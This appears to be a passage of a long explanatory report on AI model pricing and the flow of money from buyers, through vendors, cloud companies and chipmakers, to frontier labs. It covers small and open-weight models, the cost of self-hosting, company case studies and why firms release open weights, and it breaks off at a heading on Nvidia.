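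#### What a buyer withholds by moving down

The table shows what a company would pay OpenAI each month, at current standard prices, for 100 million tokens of input and 20 million tokens of output. The rates for Terra and Luna are the ones OpenAI charges for its work and coding products, and its API price for Luna is the same.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
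|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $400 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $20 |

Moving from Astra to Luna cuts the company's bill from $1,600 to $20. OpenAI does not publish the cost of serving each model, but it could keep at most $20 from the Luna bill. It would keep that little from the Astra bill only if Astra cost $1,580 to serve, nearly 99% of its price. The move therefore almost certainly reduces OpenAI's surplus from this customer, although OpenAI may sell the freed capacity to somebody else.

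The saving shrinks if Luna cannot do all the work. Suppose the company tries everything on Luna and then sends the hardest 10% to Astra. It pays $20 for Luna and $160 for Astra, or $180 in total. That is still far less than the $1,600 bill for Astra alone, but it is nine times the bill for Luna alone, and almost 90% of it pays for the frontier model.

Such arrangements are common. In June, *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, described tools that send most of an AI agent's work to cheap models and use the best versions of ChatGPT or Claude only for complex tasks. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, often using other software. Executives who used these tools said they could cut the cost of some work by up to 95%.

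Low prices can also lead customers to use more. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives large-scale document analysis as an example of work that cheaper models can make economical to run broadly. The company in the example would have to use Luna 80 times as much before its bill returned to $1,600, which is a lot for the same job but possible if it finds many new ones. A buyer who switches to pay less should watch the bill as well as the price.

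### Why small models depend on large ones

Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. If they have full access to the teacher, they can also train the small model on the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone, because they show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

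Google used this method for Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024, with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher. Labs rarely publish the full recipe for a commercial model, so outsiders usually cannot tell how much a large model contributed to a particular small one. Large models can also contribute indirectly. Anthropic uses Claude to generate and process training data, run experiments and write code, according to an amended version of the prospectus cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

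A lab deciding whether a large model is worth its training cost can therefore count the sales of small models made from it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the lab expects the large model to bring in $900 million after serving costs. The large model alone would lose $100 million. If it also makes possible a small model that brings in $200 million after its own costs, the small model's customers turn that loss into a $100 million profit.

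A lab could sometimes have made an acceptable small model without the newest large one, such as by using last year's model as the teacher. In that case, the newest training run should get credit only for how much it improved the small model. Small-model customers also pay so much less per token that it takes a great many of them to affect a lab's plans. Buying Luna still adds to the return on frontier training, but much less than buying Astra for the same work.

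### Three kinds of specialised system

Some products for one profession or task use a model that can do nothing else, some use a small language model tuned for one job, and some send every request to a frontier model.

#### Narrow predictors

Narrow predictors include AlphaFold and systems that look for tumours in scans or transcribe speech. They can be very useful even though they cannot write an essay or plan a holiday.

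Some of the best evidence for specialised models comes from breast screening. Lång, Josefsson, Larsson and colleagues (2023) reported early results in *The Lancet Oncology* from a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as was normal in Sweden. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists. Screening with AI found at least as many cancers with 44% less reading work. No chatbot was involved, and a hospital that buys such a system doesn't need to pay a frontier lab for its predictions.

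A specialised system can still come from a company in the frontier race. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, for example, though biologists can use AlphaFold's database of predictions without paying, and researchers elsewhere have built alternatives.

A general tool can become the official replacement for a narrow one, as in speech recognition. OpenAI will remove Whisper, its 2022 speech recogniser, from the API on 26 February 2027 and recommends its newer GPT-branded transcription models. The live version of these costs $0.017 a minute, or about $1 an hour. Because OpenAI published Whisper's weights, people can keep running their own copies after the API version closes.

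#### Small language models tuned for one job

A company can fine-tune a small general language model, which means training it further on examples of one task, such as deciding which department should handle a complaint. The fine-tuned model may be worse than the original at everything else, but the company only needs it to sort complaints.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model need not pay a frontier lab each time the tuned version runs. If it tunes a closed model, the lab still charges for every token, and the tuned version stops working when the lab retires the original. OpenAI has closed its own fine-tuning service to new customers, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Versions tuned from GPT-4.1 will stop working a week later.

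#### Products that call a frontier model

An AI legal assistant or customer-service product may have no model of its own. When a user asks a question, the vendor's software adds instructions and relevant documents, sends everything to a frontier lab, and displays the reply under the vendor's name. The customer pays the vendor, which pays the lab for the tokens.

Labs also sell the models behind such products under specialised names. OpenAI's price list has GPT-6.2 Astra Law under "Specialized models" at $8 and $40, the same prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI describes the legal version as a configuration. GPT-6 Rosalind, for the life sciences, costs $10 and $50. A buyer looking for a specialised system to avoid the frontier could easily end up with one of these.

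### How money passes through a product

The vendor's price may not show how much money reaches a lab. For example, eesel, which sells AI for customer support, charges from $299 a month for 500 support tickets or chats, including the cost of the model, according to its *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026). That is about 60 cents per ticket or chat.

Suppose a vendor charging the same price uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens for each ticket. With Claude Opus 5.5, each ticket costs the vendor 10 cents, and Anthropic receives $50 of the customer's $299. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens on Anthropic's October price list, each ticket costs 2.5 cents, and Anthropic receives $12.50. With an open-weight model on the vendor's own machines, Anthropic would receive nothing. The customer would pay $299 in all three cases.

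In June 2025, most of Anthropic's revenue reportedly came from selling its models to other companies, and many coding products ran on those models (Silicon UK, *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*). Anthropic does not name the five customers that supply about a quarter of its revenue (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*), so outsiders cannot tell how much of that money came from subscriptions to those customers' products.

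Software vendors can also buy Claude through a cloud company. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate, if a vendor spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic receives $84 and Amazon keeps $16. A customer who checks only whether the vendor pays Anthropic directly would miss this indirect payment.

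#### Finding out which model a product uses

The vendor's list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle personal data on its behalf, is a good place to start. European data protection law requires a vendor that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before using a subprocessor, so many vendors publish a list and announce changes. If the list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, some of the product's data probably goes to one of their models.

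The list doesn't always show which models a vendor uses. An entry for Amazon Web Services might mean that the vendor runs Claude there, runs an open-weight model there, or only stores files there. The list also seldom shows what share of requests goes to each model, and a vendor may leave a lab off if it sends that lab no personal data. Some companies disclose elsewhere whose models they use. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an analysis by the AI software company AllMind, mentions that AllMind builds on models from several vendors, including Anthropic.

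A buyer who needs a clearer answer can ask the vendor which model handles each task, whether customers can choose another, and whether the product falls back on a frontier model when the first one fails. A large customer can also put the answers in a contract. This may achieve more than cancelling, because a vendor that changes its default model redirects the payments of all its customers.

### How much work can small models take over?

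The most prominent argument that small models work well enough to replace frontier models comes from researchers mainly at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents mostly use models for repetitive, narrow tasks, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

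The researchers first cite test results. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models of about 30 billion on common-sense reasoning and coding while running around 15 times as fast. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at choosing and using software tools. The researchers also estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 billion to 175 billion parameters.

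The researchers then examined three open-source agents and estimated how many of their requests to large models a specialised small model could handle reliably. The estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office tasks, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. The researchers based these figures on their judgement of the kinds of request involved and did not test them by replacing the large models.

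Even if the estimates are right, the hardest requests would still go to a large model. If an agent moves 60% of its requests from Astra to Luna, and all requests are the same length, the requests that stay cost 40% of the original bill and those that move add less than 1%. The saving is smaller if the requests that stay are longer, as hard ones often are.

Nvidia has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it publishes small models, and cheap AI that runs on many devices can create demand for its chips. But it also has an interest in large models, since it sells chips to the companies that train them. The paper is a position paper, and its authors invited criticism.

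Independent research gives the argument some support. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification* (Bucher and Martini, 2024), small tuned models consistently did better than ChatGPT and Claude Opus, which received instructions but no examples. The tasks included detecting emotions in text and sorting political statements by their position. The frontier models in that study are now old, but newer general models offer the least advantage in tasks like sorting text into fixed categories.

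General models have also beaten specialists. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could match models tuned for medicine. With carefully designed prompts and no medical tuning, GPT-4 scored above 90% on a set of medical exam questions and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist. The team was mainly from Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and so also had an interest in the result. The two results are compatible, because a medical exam requires wide knowledge and several steps of reasoning, whereas sorting a statement into a category requires much less.

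Businesses have since tried such replacements with real customers. The Wall Street Journal article reports that Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and the Chinese GLM models. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, found that DeepSeek's V4 handled email and calendars as well as Claude Sonnet did, at a tenth of the cost. Lindy still uses a more advanced Anthropic model for its own programming. The newspaper selected these successes, and V4 is not a small model, but they fit the pattern of using cheap models for routine work and frontier models for the hardest tasks.

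Inc. Russia reports the same advice from Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, which makes money by running and tuning open-weight models. He added that companies should compare the cost per successful task, since errors and retries can cancel out a low price per token.

### The case for building tools

Some people want specialised systems to replace the race altogether. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, wide generality and the ability to act on their own. Systems with only one or two of these properties, which he calls tool AI, are easier to understand and control. He thinks they could deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and scientific discoveries,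 without the risk of losing control. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run models, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had already questioned whether advanced AI needed to be a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, that together could do anything a general system could. One service might design a circuit and another test it, and people could choose how to combine them.

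By this argument, paying for a specialised system, such as a cancer detector, withholds money from frontier labs and also helps to show that useful AI can be profitable without being general. But tool AI and specialised systems are not the same thing. A general chatbot that takes few actions on its own can count as a tool under Aguirre's definition, and a subscription to it may still fund a frontier lab. A narrow system that acts without supervision, such as a weapon, could be dangerous for other reasons.

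The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents in the market. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, which is slow and expensive. An agent can also learn faster by choosing which data to collect and which experiments to run. If he is right, customers who buy tools will face growing pressure to let them act on their own, and only a rule that applies to everyone could hold that pressure back. Agents have spread since then, which fits his prediction but does not show that a legal limit would fail.

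#### Do tools need general models?

Another objection is that narrow systems often need general ones to make their training data. In the procedure that Belcak and colleagues recommend, a company first records the requests its agent sends to a large model and the replies it receives. It removes sensitive information and groups the requests by task. It then chooses a small model for each group and tunes it on those examples, of which 10,000 to 100,000 are enough. The company repeats the process as its needs change.

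Some of the small models the researchers cite have a similar history. Microsoft trained phi-1, a predecessor of Phi-2, partly on about a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (Gunasekar, Zhang, Aneja and colleagues, 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need*). A small model's success can therefore depend on a larger model whose maker is not paid when people use the small one.

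The objection applies to some narrow systems more than others. AlphaFold 2 was trained mainly on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. Systems that read medical scans are trained on scans and diagnoses, and Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts. Narrow systems depend most on general models where the task involves open-ended language and good human examples are scarce or expensive.

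When a tool does need a general model, the payment can be small. A company that used GPT-6.2 Astra to generate 100,000 training examples, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would pay OpenAI $3,600. The company in the earlier example would spend $19,200 a year if it sent all its work to Astra, so it could recover the $3,600 in about ten weeks, not counting the cost of tuning and running its own model. It would pay OpenAI again only when it needed new examples.

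Developers can also keep making narrow tools even if general models stop improving, because existing models can still write training examples for any task they do well. A developer can lose access to a closed model when the lab retires it, but can keep using an open-weight model they have downloaded.

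## Who is paid when a buyer runs an open-weight model?

Downloading an open-weight model is usually free, but running it takes computing power. A buyer can pay the developer, an independent inference provider or a large cloud company to run the model, or run it on their own hardware. Several companies may offer the same model, so the choice of model does not determine who gets paid.

### Four routes for the payment

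Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, charges about half as much for it as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to TechCentral.ie. Someone who switches from Claude to Moonshot's service stops funding Anthropic and starts funding a company that is trying to catch up with it. Like Anthropic, Moonshot can put whatever revenue is left after serving costs toward its next model.

Some open-weight models come from frontier labs. Google publishes the Gemma models and OpenAI has published gpt-oss (Kulp, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, 2026). Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days after releasing Muse Wonder, its first frontier model (Patience, *Patience on AI*, 2026). A buyer who pays Google to run Gemma is therefore paying a frontier lab, but Google gets no fee if the buyer runs Gemma elsewhere.

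According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks AI, an independent inference provider, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year in July, and its customers include Uber and Shopify. Baseten, DeepInfra and Together AI are in the same business. Most open-weight licences let a provider run a model without paying its developer. But some restrict commercial use, as Gillin notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), so a provider may need its own agreement with the developer, which could include a fee.

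A provider's customer may still pay a frontier lab. Fireworks advises keeping powerful models for the hardest problems, and if a customer uses a closed model for those, part of its spending goes to that model's developer.

Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host open models or rent out machines on which customers can install one. A buyer who runs a model on hardware at home or in the office pays the manufacturer and the shop once for the hardware, and then pays the electricity company.

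| Route | Who earns | Does that firm train frontier models? | Does it own part of another company that does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, such as Moonshot or Meta | Meta does; Moonshot is a few months behind | Usually not |
| Independent inference provider | The provider, such as Fireworks AI, and its suppliers of chips and computing power | Usually not | Usually not, but its suppliers may |
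| Large cloud company | Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Google does; Amazon and Microsoft also train general models | Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic; Microsoft owns parts of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The buyer's own hardware | Hardware makers such as Nvidia, shops and electricity companies | Nvidia trains open models that trail the frontier | Nvidia has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI |

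### Renting from Anthropic's shareholders

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. After the November listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

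Resales by cloud companies made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a firm spends $100 a month on Claude Opus 5.5 through Amazon, Amazon keeps $16 and Anthropic gets $84, at the average fee Business Standard reported for 2025. If the firm moves the same work to an open model on Amazon that costs half as much, Anthropic gets nothing from the firm, but Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, takes in $50 instead of $16. Amazon's profit may not rise, because it has to pay for the machines out of that $50 and loses whatever part of the $84 Anthropic would have spent on Amazon's computers.

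Before Anthropic's listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion, together more than a quarter of the $141.1 billion it had raised. Google invested another $10 billion at the listing. Amazon has also committed up to $15 billion more if certain conditions are met, and Google has made further commitments tied to performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Renting a server to run Kimi does not trigger any of those further payments, because their terms concern Anthropic.

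Renting cloud machines can temporarily reduce the computing capacity available to labs. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs, or those of other customers, first. While chips are scarce, a machine that a bank rents to run Kimi is not available to train Claude. Over several years, though, the bank's rent helps pay for new data centres, and the cloud company may rent some of that capacity to labs.

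Choosing Microsoft's cloud, Azure, raises the same problem with OpenAI. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power and one of its investors. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Microsoft also bought $1 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving its models, went to Microsoft. A buyer can avoid all three cloud companies by renting from a smaller one with no stake in a lab, but that company probably buys its chips from Nvidia.

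### Nvidia's sales and its stakes in labs

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* splits the data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The remaining $8.2 billion, or 7% of total revenue, came from sales outside data centres, which would include a home user's graphics card.

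Open-weight models run on the same chips as closed ones, so a buyer who leaves a frontier lab may still be paying for Nvidia's chips. This is one reason Nvidia promotes open weights. In an earlier set of results, it promoted the savings that Fireworks, Together AI and other providers had made by running open models on its Blackwell chips.

Nvidia invests part of its profit in the labs. It has a stake of about $30 billion in OpenAI, and in January it put $10 billion into xAI, now part of SpaceX, according to TechSpot. In November it bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares, or 0.91% of the company. That purchase was almost a tenth of the $107.3 billion that Anthropic and its co-founders raised, based on figures in Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

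Nvidia supports other companies as well as labs. Even before the Anthropic purchase, it held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026) reports criticism that these deals are circular, because Nvidia helps finance companies that then spend heavily on its chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the concern and predicted large returns.

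Almost anyone who buys a new computer able to run a language model pays part of the price to an Anthropic shareholder, even if the computer has no Nvidia chips. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, bought $2.5 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing. Micron, which makes memory, bought $1 billion. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which makes the main processors in Apple's computers as well as Nvidia's chips, bought $500 million. Buying a used computer avoids paying the manufacturers directly, though demand for used machines may make new ones easier to sell.

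### Paying a lab and enriching its investors

Amazon makes money whether a customer buys Claude through it or rents a server to run an open-weight model, but only the Claude purchase obliges it to pay Anthropic. Amazon could invest its server profit in Anthropic, but it would get shares in return, and it could instead build a warehouse or pay off debt.

One customer's payment is unlikely to affect Nvidia's decision to invest in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Its investments in them, about $50 billion, are less than the $65.3 billion profit it made in its latest quarter, so it could have made them even if it had sold many fewer chips. A large boycott of chips, however, would leave Nvidia with less to invest and might also lower the value of the companies it invests in.

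If many buyers switched from closed models to open ones on the same cloud machines, Amazon and Nvidia might remain just as rich, but the labs would have less revenue and so look like worse investments. Amazon and Nvidia could still fund the labs but would have less reason to. This is the strongest argument that paying Amazon to run Kimi is better than paying for Claude.

Circular deals weaken that case. If Nvidia invests in a lab partly so that the lab can keep buying its chips, it might invest more when the lab's own revenue falls short. Amazon and Google also have reason to support a customer that has promised each of them over $100 billion. These companies could not indefinitely support a lab with no prospect of paying them back, but they could soften the effect of a boycott for some time.

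A buyer who wants to deprive labs of money should give most weight to payments that reach a lab as part of the sale. It is much harder to avoid enriching the labs' backers at all, since they include the largest cloud companies and most of the important chipmakers.

### What self-hosting costs

Owning the hardware gives the buyer the most control over who gets paid, but the cost varies greatly with the model's size and how much work it does.

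#### At home

In *Conversations-32*, the newsletter writer figue compared a $2,400-a-year Claude subscription with a home system that could run the largest open models well, and estimated that the hardware would cost about $250,000. If it lasted five years, that would be $50,000 a year, or about 21 times the subscription, before electricity and maintenance. The writer discloses selling discounted access to models by the token, which is a reason to make both subscriptions and self-hosting look unattractive.

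The division is correct, but the comparison assumes that one person needs a very large model at high speed and pays alone for a machine that could serve many. Patience reports that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's powerful desktop computers. The memory required makes this plausible. If each parameter is compressed to four bits, or half a byte, the weights take up about 408 gigabytes, and in 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $9,500.

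Memory has become more expensive since then, so suppose a pair now costs $25,000. Over five years that is $5,000 a year, about twice the price of the subscription instead of 21 times. The pair would be slower than a system built from data-centre chips, as figue warns about such machines. The $250,000 figure is reasonable for a fast private system running the largest models, but a large model can be run at home for less.

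A small model is far cheaper to run than a large one. At four bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen 3.8-27B take up about 13.5 gigabytes, so the model can run on a good desktop or laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. If the computer draws an extra 200 watts for two hours a day and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's use costs about $29. Buying a $2,000 computer to run the model and keeping it for five years raises the total to about $429 a year. A $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, so the saving depends on already owning the computer, and the user gets a much weaker model than the subscription provides.

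Buying an expensive system could also fail to reduce the labs' funding, because Nvidia invests in them. Suppose half of figue's $250,000 went to Nvidia, which made 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales in its latest quarter. Nvidia would earn about $70,000. Its $50 billion in the three labs equals about 19% of a year's profit at its latest pace. If it invested that share of the $70,000 in labs, they would receive around $13,500, slightly more than the $12,000 in subscriptions that Anthropic would lose over five years. This estimate probably overstates the effect of one sale, because Nvidia already has plenty of cash. Even so, it is very uncertain that spending $250,000 this way would reduce the labs' funding.

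#### In a business

A business can share a server among many employees or customers, so what matters most is how busy it keeps the machine. The example below uses figue's $250,000 system and these assumptions:

- **Hardware:** the system lasts five years and costs $50,000 a year.
- **Power:** it draws 10 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about $13,000 a year.
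- **Staff:** it takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, or $50,000.
- **Capacity:** it can process 6,000 tokens a second at most, five-sixths of them input and one-sixth output.

The total is about $113,000 a year. The cost per token then depends on utilisation, the share of the machine's capacity that the business uses.

| Utilisation | Tokens per year | Cost per million tokens |
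|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 billion | $60 |
| 5% | 9.5 billion | $12 |
| 18% | 34 billion | $3.32 |
| 50% | 95 billion | $1.20 |
| 100% | 189 billion | $0.60 |

For the same mix of input and output, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $6.67 per million tokens and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much, about $3.33. The business therefore needs to use around 18% of the server's capacity, equivalent to a little over four hours a day at full speed, before owning it costs less than paying Moonshot. If the business used existing staff at no extra cost, it would need to use only about 10%.

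The company in the earlier comparison of OpenAI's prices uses 100 million tokens of input and 20 million of output a month. It would pay about $4,800 a year for Kimi through Moonshot's service and $19,200 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its own server would cost $113,000 and sit idle more than 99% of the time. At that level of use, paying an inference provider is a much cheaper way to avoid a frontier lab than running a server.

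Some hosted models are so cheap that the server would never become the less expensive option. Khaleej Times' *Cheaper AI is better* (2026) reports that Citi found Chinese models priced as low as 18 cents per million tokens. The server costs 60 cents per million even at full use. A model that cheap is probably small and would run faster on the same server, but the owner would still have to keep the server very busy.

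Chenyu Zhao of Fireworks gave a similar threshold, based on his own business, at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki. According to Inc. Russia, he said that a product with 10,000 to 100,000 users might cost $10,000 to $100,000 a month in AI, and that adapting cheaper models is worth it at that point. The server in the example costs about $9,400 a month. Iz Beltagy, who directs AI research at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that open models become an obvious option once a company has enough traffic for costs to matter. He said regulated businesses that need to keep data on their own machines, such as banks and hospitals, have another reason to use open models.

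The staff assumption may be too low, especially in the first year, because companies have to choose a model, test it, check the download for malicious software and decide who may use it for what. Using an inference provider avoids much of the hardware work but introduces other risks. Fireworks disclosed two security incidents this autumn in which attackers accessed some customers' data, including that of Notion and Uber.

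### What companies have done

AT&T, the American telecoms company, used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for customer service, transcribing calls and writing code. As its bills rose, it began moving work to open models, which accounted for 20% of its AI use in May and 40% by September. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, said in a New York Times interview republished by The Indian Express that the share might reach 60% within months. He also said AT&T was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year.

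AT&T later set a target of 70% within a year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report. In the server example, owning the machine became cheaper than paying Moonshot once usage reached 34 billion tokens a year. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, more than enough to justify its own hardware.

AT&T's choice of models shows how commercial buyers differ from boycotters. It has studied Chinese models but does not use them. It works with Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and both companies also train frontier models. If AT&T runs Gemma and Llama on its own machines, it pays Google and Meta no per-use fee, but it has still built its services around their technology.

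AT&T may be sending as many requests to closed models as before, or more, even though open models rose from 20% to 40% of its use. Closed models' share fell from 80% to 60%, but if total use grew by more than a third over the same months, AT&T used closed models more than before. The reported savings make a fall in spending more likely, but AT&T has not published how much it pays each lab.

In January, Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July it was on course to spend $10 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold increase, and the company began sending some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models.

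Kuruvila believes frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable are already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, according to 凤凰网. Weaker models may not be able to do those tasks yet, but open models could within months if they keep following the frontier as closely as they have recently.

Model costs pushed the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June, as Constantin reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (2026). At that point Harvey was spending $150 to deliver every $100 of sales. Its margin turned positive after it switched to a model it built on Kimi K3.

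Privacy mattered more to Digital Realty, which operates data centres. It built an internal chat system on open-weight models and keeps customer data out of external frontier models, according to Infostart. For other work, it chooses between open and closed models depending on how sensitive and difficult the task is.

Most companies still use some closed models. Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to both open and closed models, told The New York Times that closed models remain best for demanding work such as coding and making images and video. DevRev, a software company, reported almost the same accuracy from open and frontier models on its own benchmark of business tasks, according to Gillin. In August, Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC told Kulp that he had not yet seen clients use open-weight models at scale, though many were asking about them.

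None of these companies said it switched to slow the frontier race. They switched to save money, so they would have reason to return if frontier labs cut prices enough. Someone with a moral objection to the labs might stay away even then, but would probably have the same difficulty replacing them for the hardest tasks.

### Keeping the most money away from frontier labs

A buyer withholds the most money from the frontier race by running an open model on a computer they already own. They pay for electricity and perhaps an occasional repair, and no lab, cloud company or chipmaker earns anything when they use the model. Someone without a suitable computer can withhold nearly as much by buying a used one.

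A fully open model does little more than an ordinary open-weight model to keep a user's money from the labs, because developers earn no fee from either when it runs at home. It does offer more independence from the labs, because users can search its training data for text written by a frontier lab's model, and other researchers can rebuild or continue the model if its developer stops. Choosing one from a non-profit or public body also avoids making a company in the race more popular.

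The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the weights, data and code for its Olmo models, but it still receives some support from the industry. In August 2025, Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation together committed $152 million to the institute's work on open models.

Users mainly give up capability. The largest version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have nearly 3 trillion. Size is an imperfect guide to quality, but a model that fits on an existing home computer will do poorly at long documents, difficult programming and other work that people buy frontier models to do. It may also be slow, and users have to install and update it without a company's support.

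A business without suitable computers can still avoid some of the funding of frontier labs by buying from an independent inference provider, preferably one running a model whose developer has no frontier lab. Some of the money goes to chipmakers, but usually none goes directly to a frontier lab. The business should ask whether the provider rents its machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and whether it pays the model's developer a share.

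Someone who needs a frontier model only occasionally can give the lab less money if they pay by the token instead of subscribing. A person who does 90% of their work on a home computer but keeps a $20 monthly subscription for the rest still pays the lab the full amount. If the rest takes 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens a month, paying by the token for GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $1.60.

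## Why do companies give away model weights, and what do they gain from users?

Training a leading model costs a great deal of money, yet several companies publish theirs for anyone to copy. A company may do this to take customers from a rival, to sell more of something else, or to attract attention and staff while it catches up. The releases may therefore be part of the frontier race, and people who switch to open weights to avoid that race may still be helping a competitor in it, even if they pay nothing.

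The reply works only if the companies have competitive motives and people who pay nothing help them get what they want. The motives are fairly easy to show, but a single user's help is often very small.

### Making a complement cheap

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer and entrepreneur Joel Spolsky argued that technology companies therefore try to make the complements of their own products as cheap as possible. He used this to explain why IBM, which earned much of its money from consulting, spent so much on free software.

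Models and chips are complements too. Suppose 1,000 businesses are each considering an AI system. Each business would need $100 worth of chips, which cost the chip seller $40 to make, and a model, for which a lab charges $100. Of the businesses, 400 value the system at $210 and the other 600 value it at $150.

1. While the lab charges for its model, the system costs $200, so only 400 businesses buy it. The chip seller makes a profit of $60 on each, or $24,000. The lab takes in $40,000.
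2. Someone publishes an equally good model for free. The system now costs $100, all 1,000 businesses buy it, and the chip seller makes $60,000.
3. The chip seller has gained $36,000. It could have spent anything up to that amount on training the free model itself and still come out ahead.
4. It could then raise the price of its chips to $140 without losing a customer, which would bring its profit to $100,000.

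The businesses are also better off, even after the price rise. The lab loses its $40,000 unless it cuts its price or offers something better.

The strategy suits some companies more than others. A chip seller with half the market would gain only $18,000 from the free model, since its rivals would sell the other half of the extra chips. Labs also buy chips, so a seller that ruined them would lose some of its best customers. Cloud companies can use the same strategy to rent out more servers.

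### The companies that release weights

#### Nvidia

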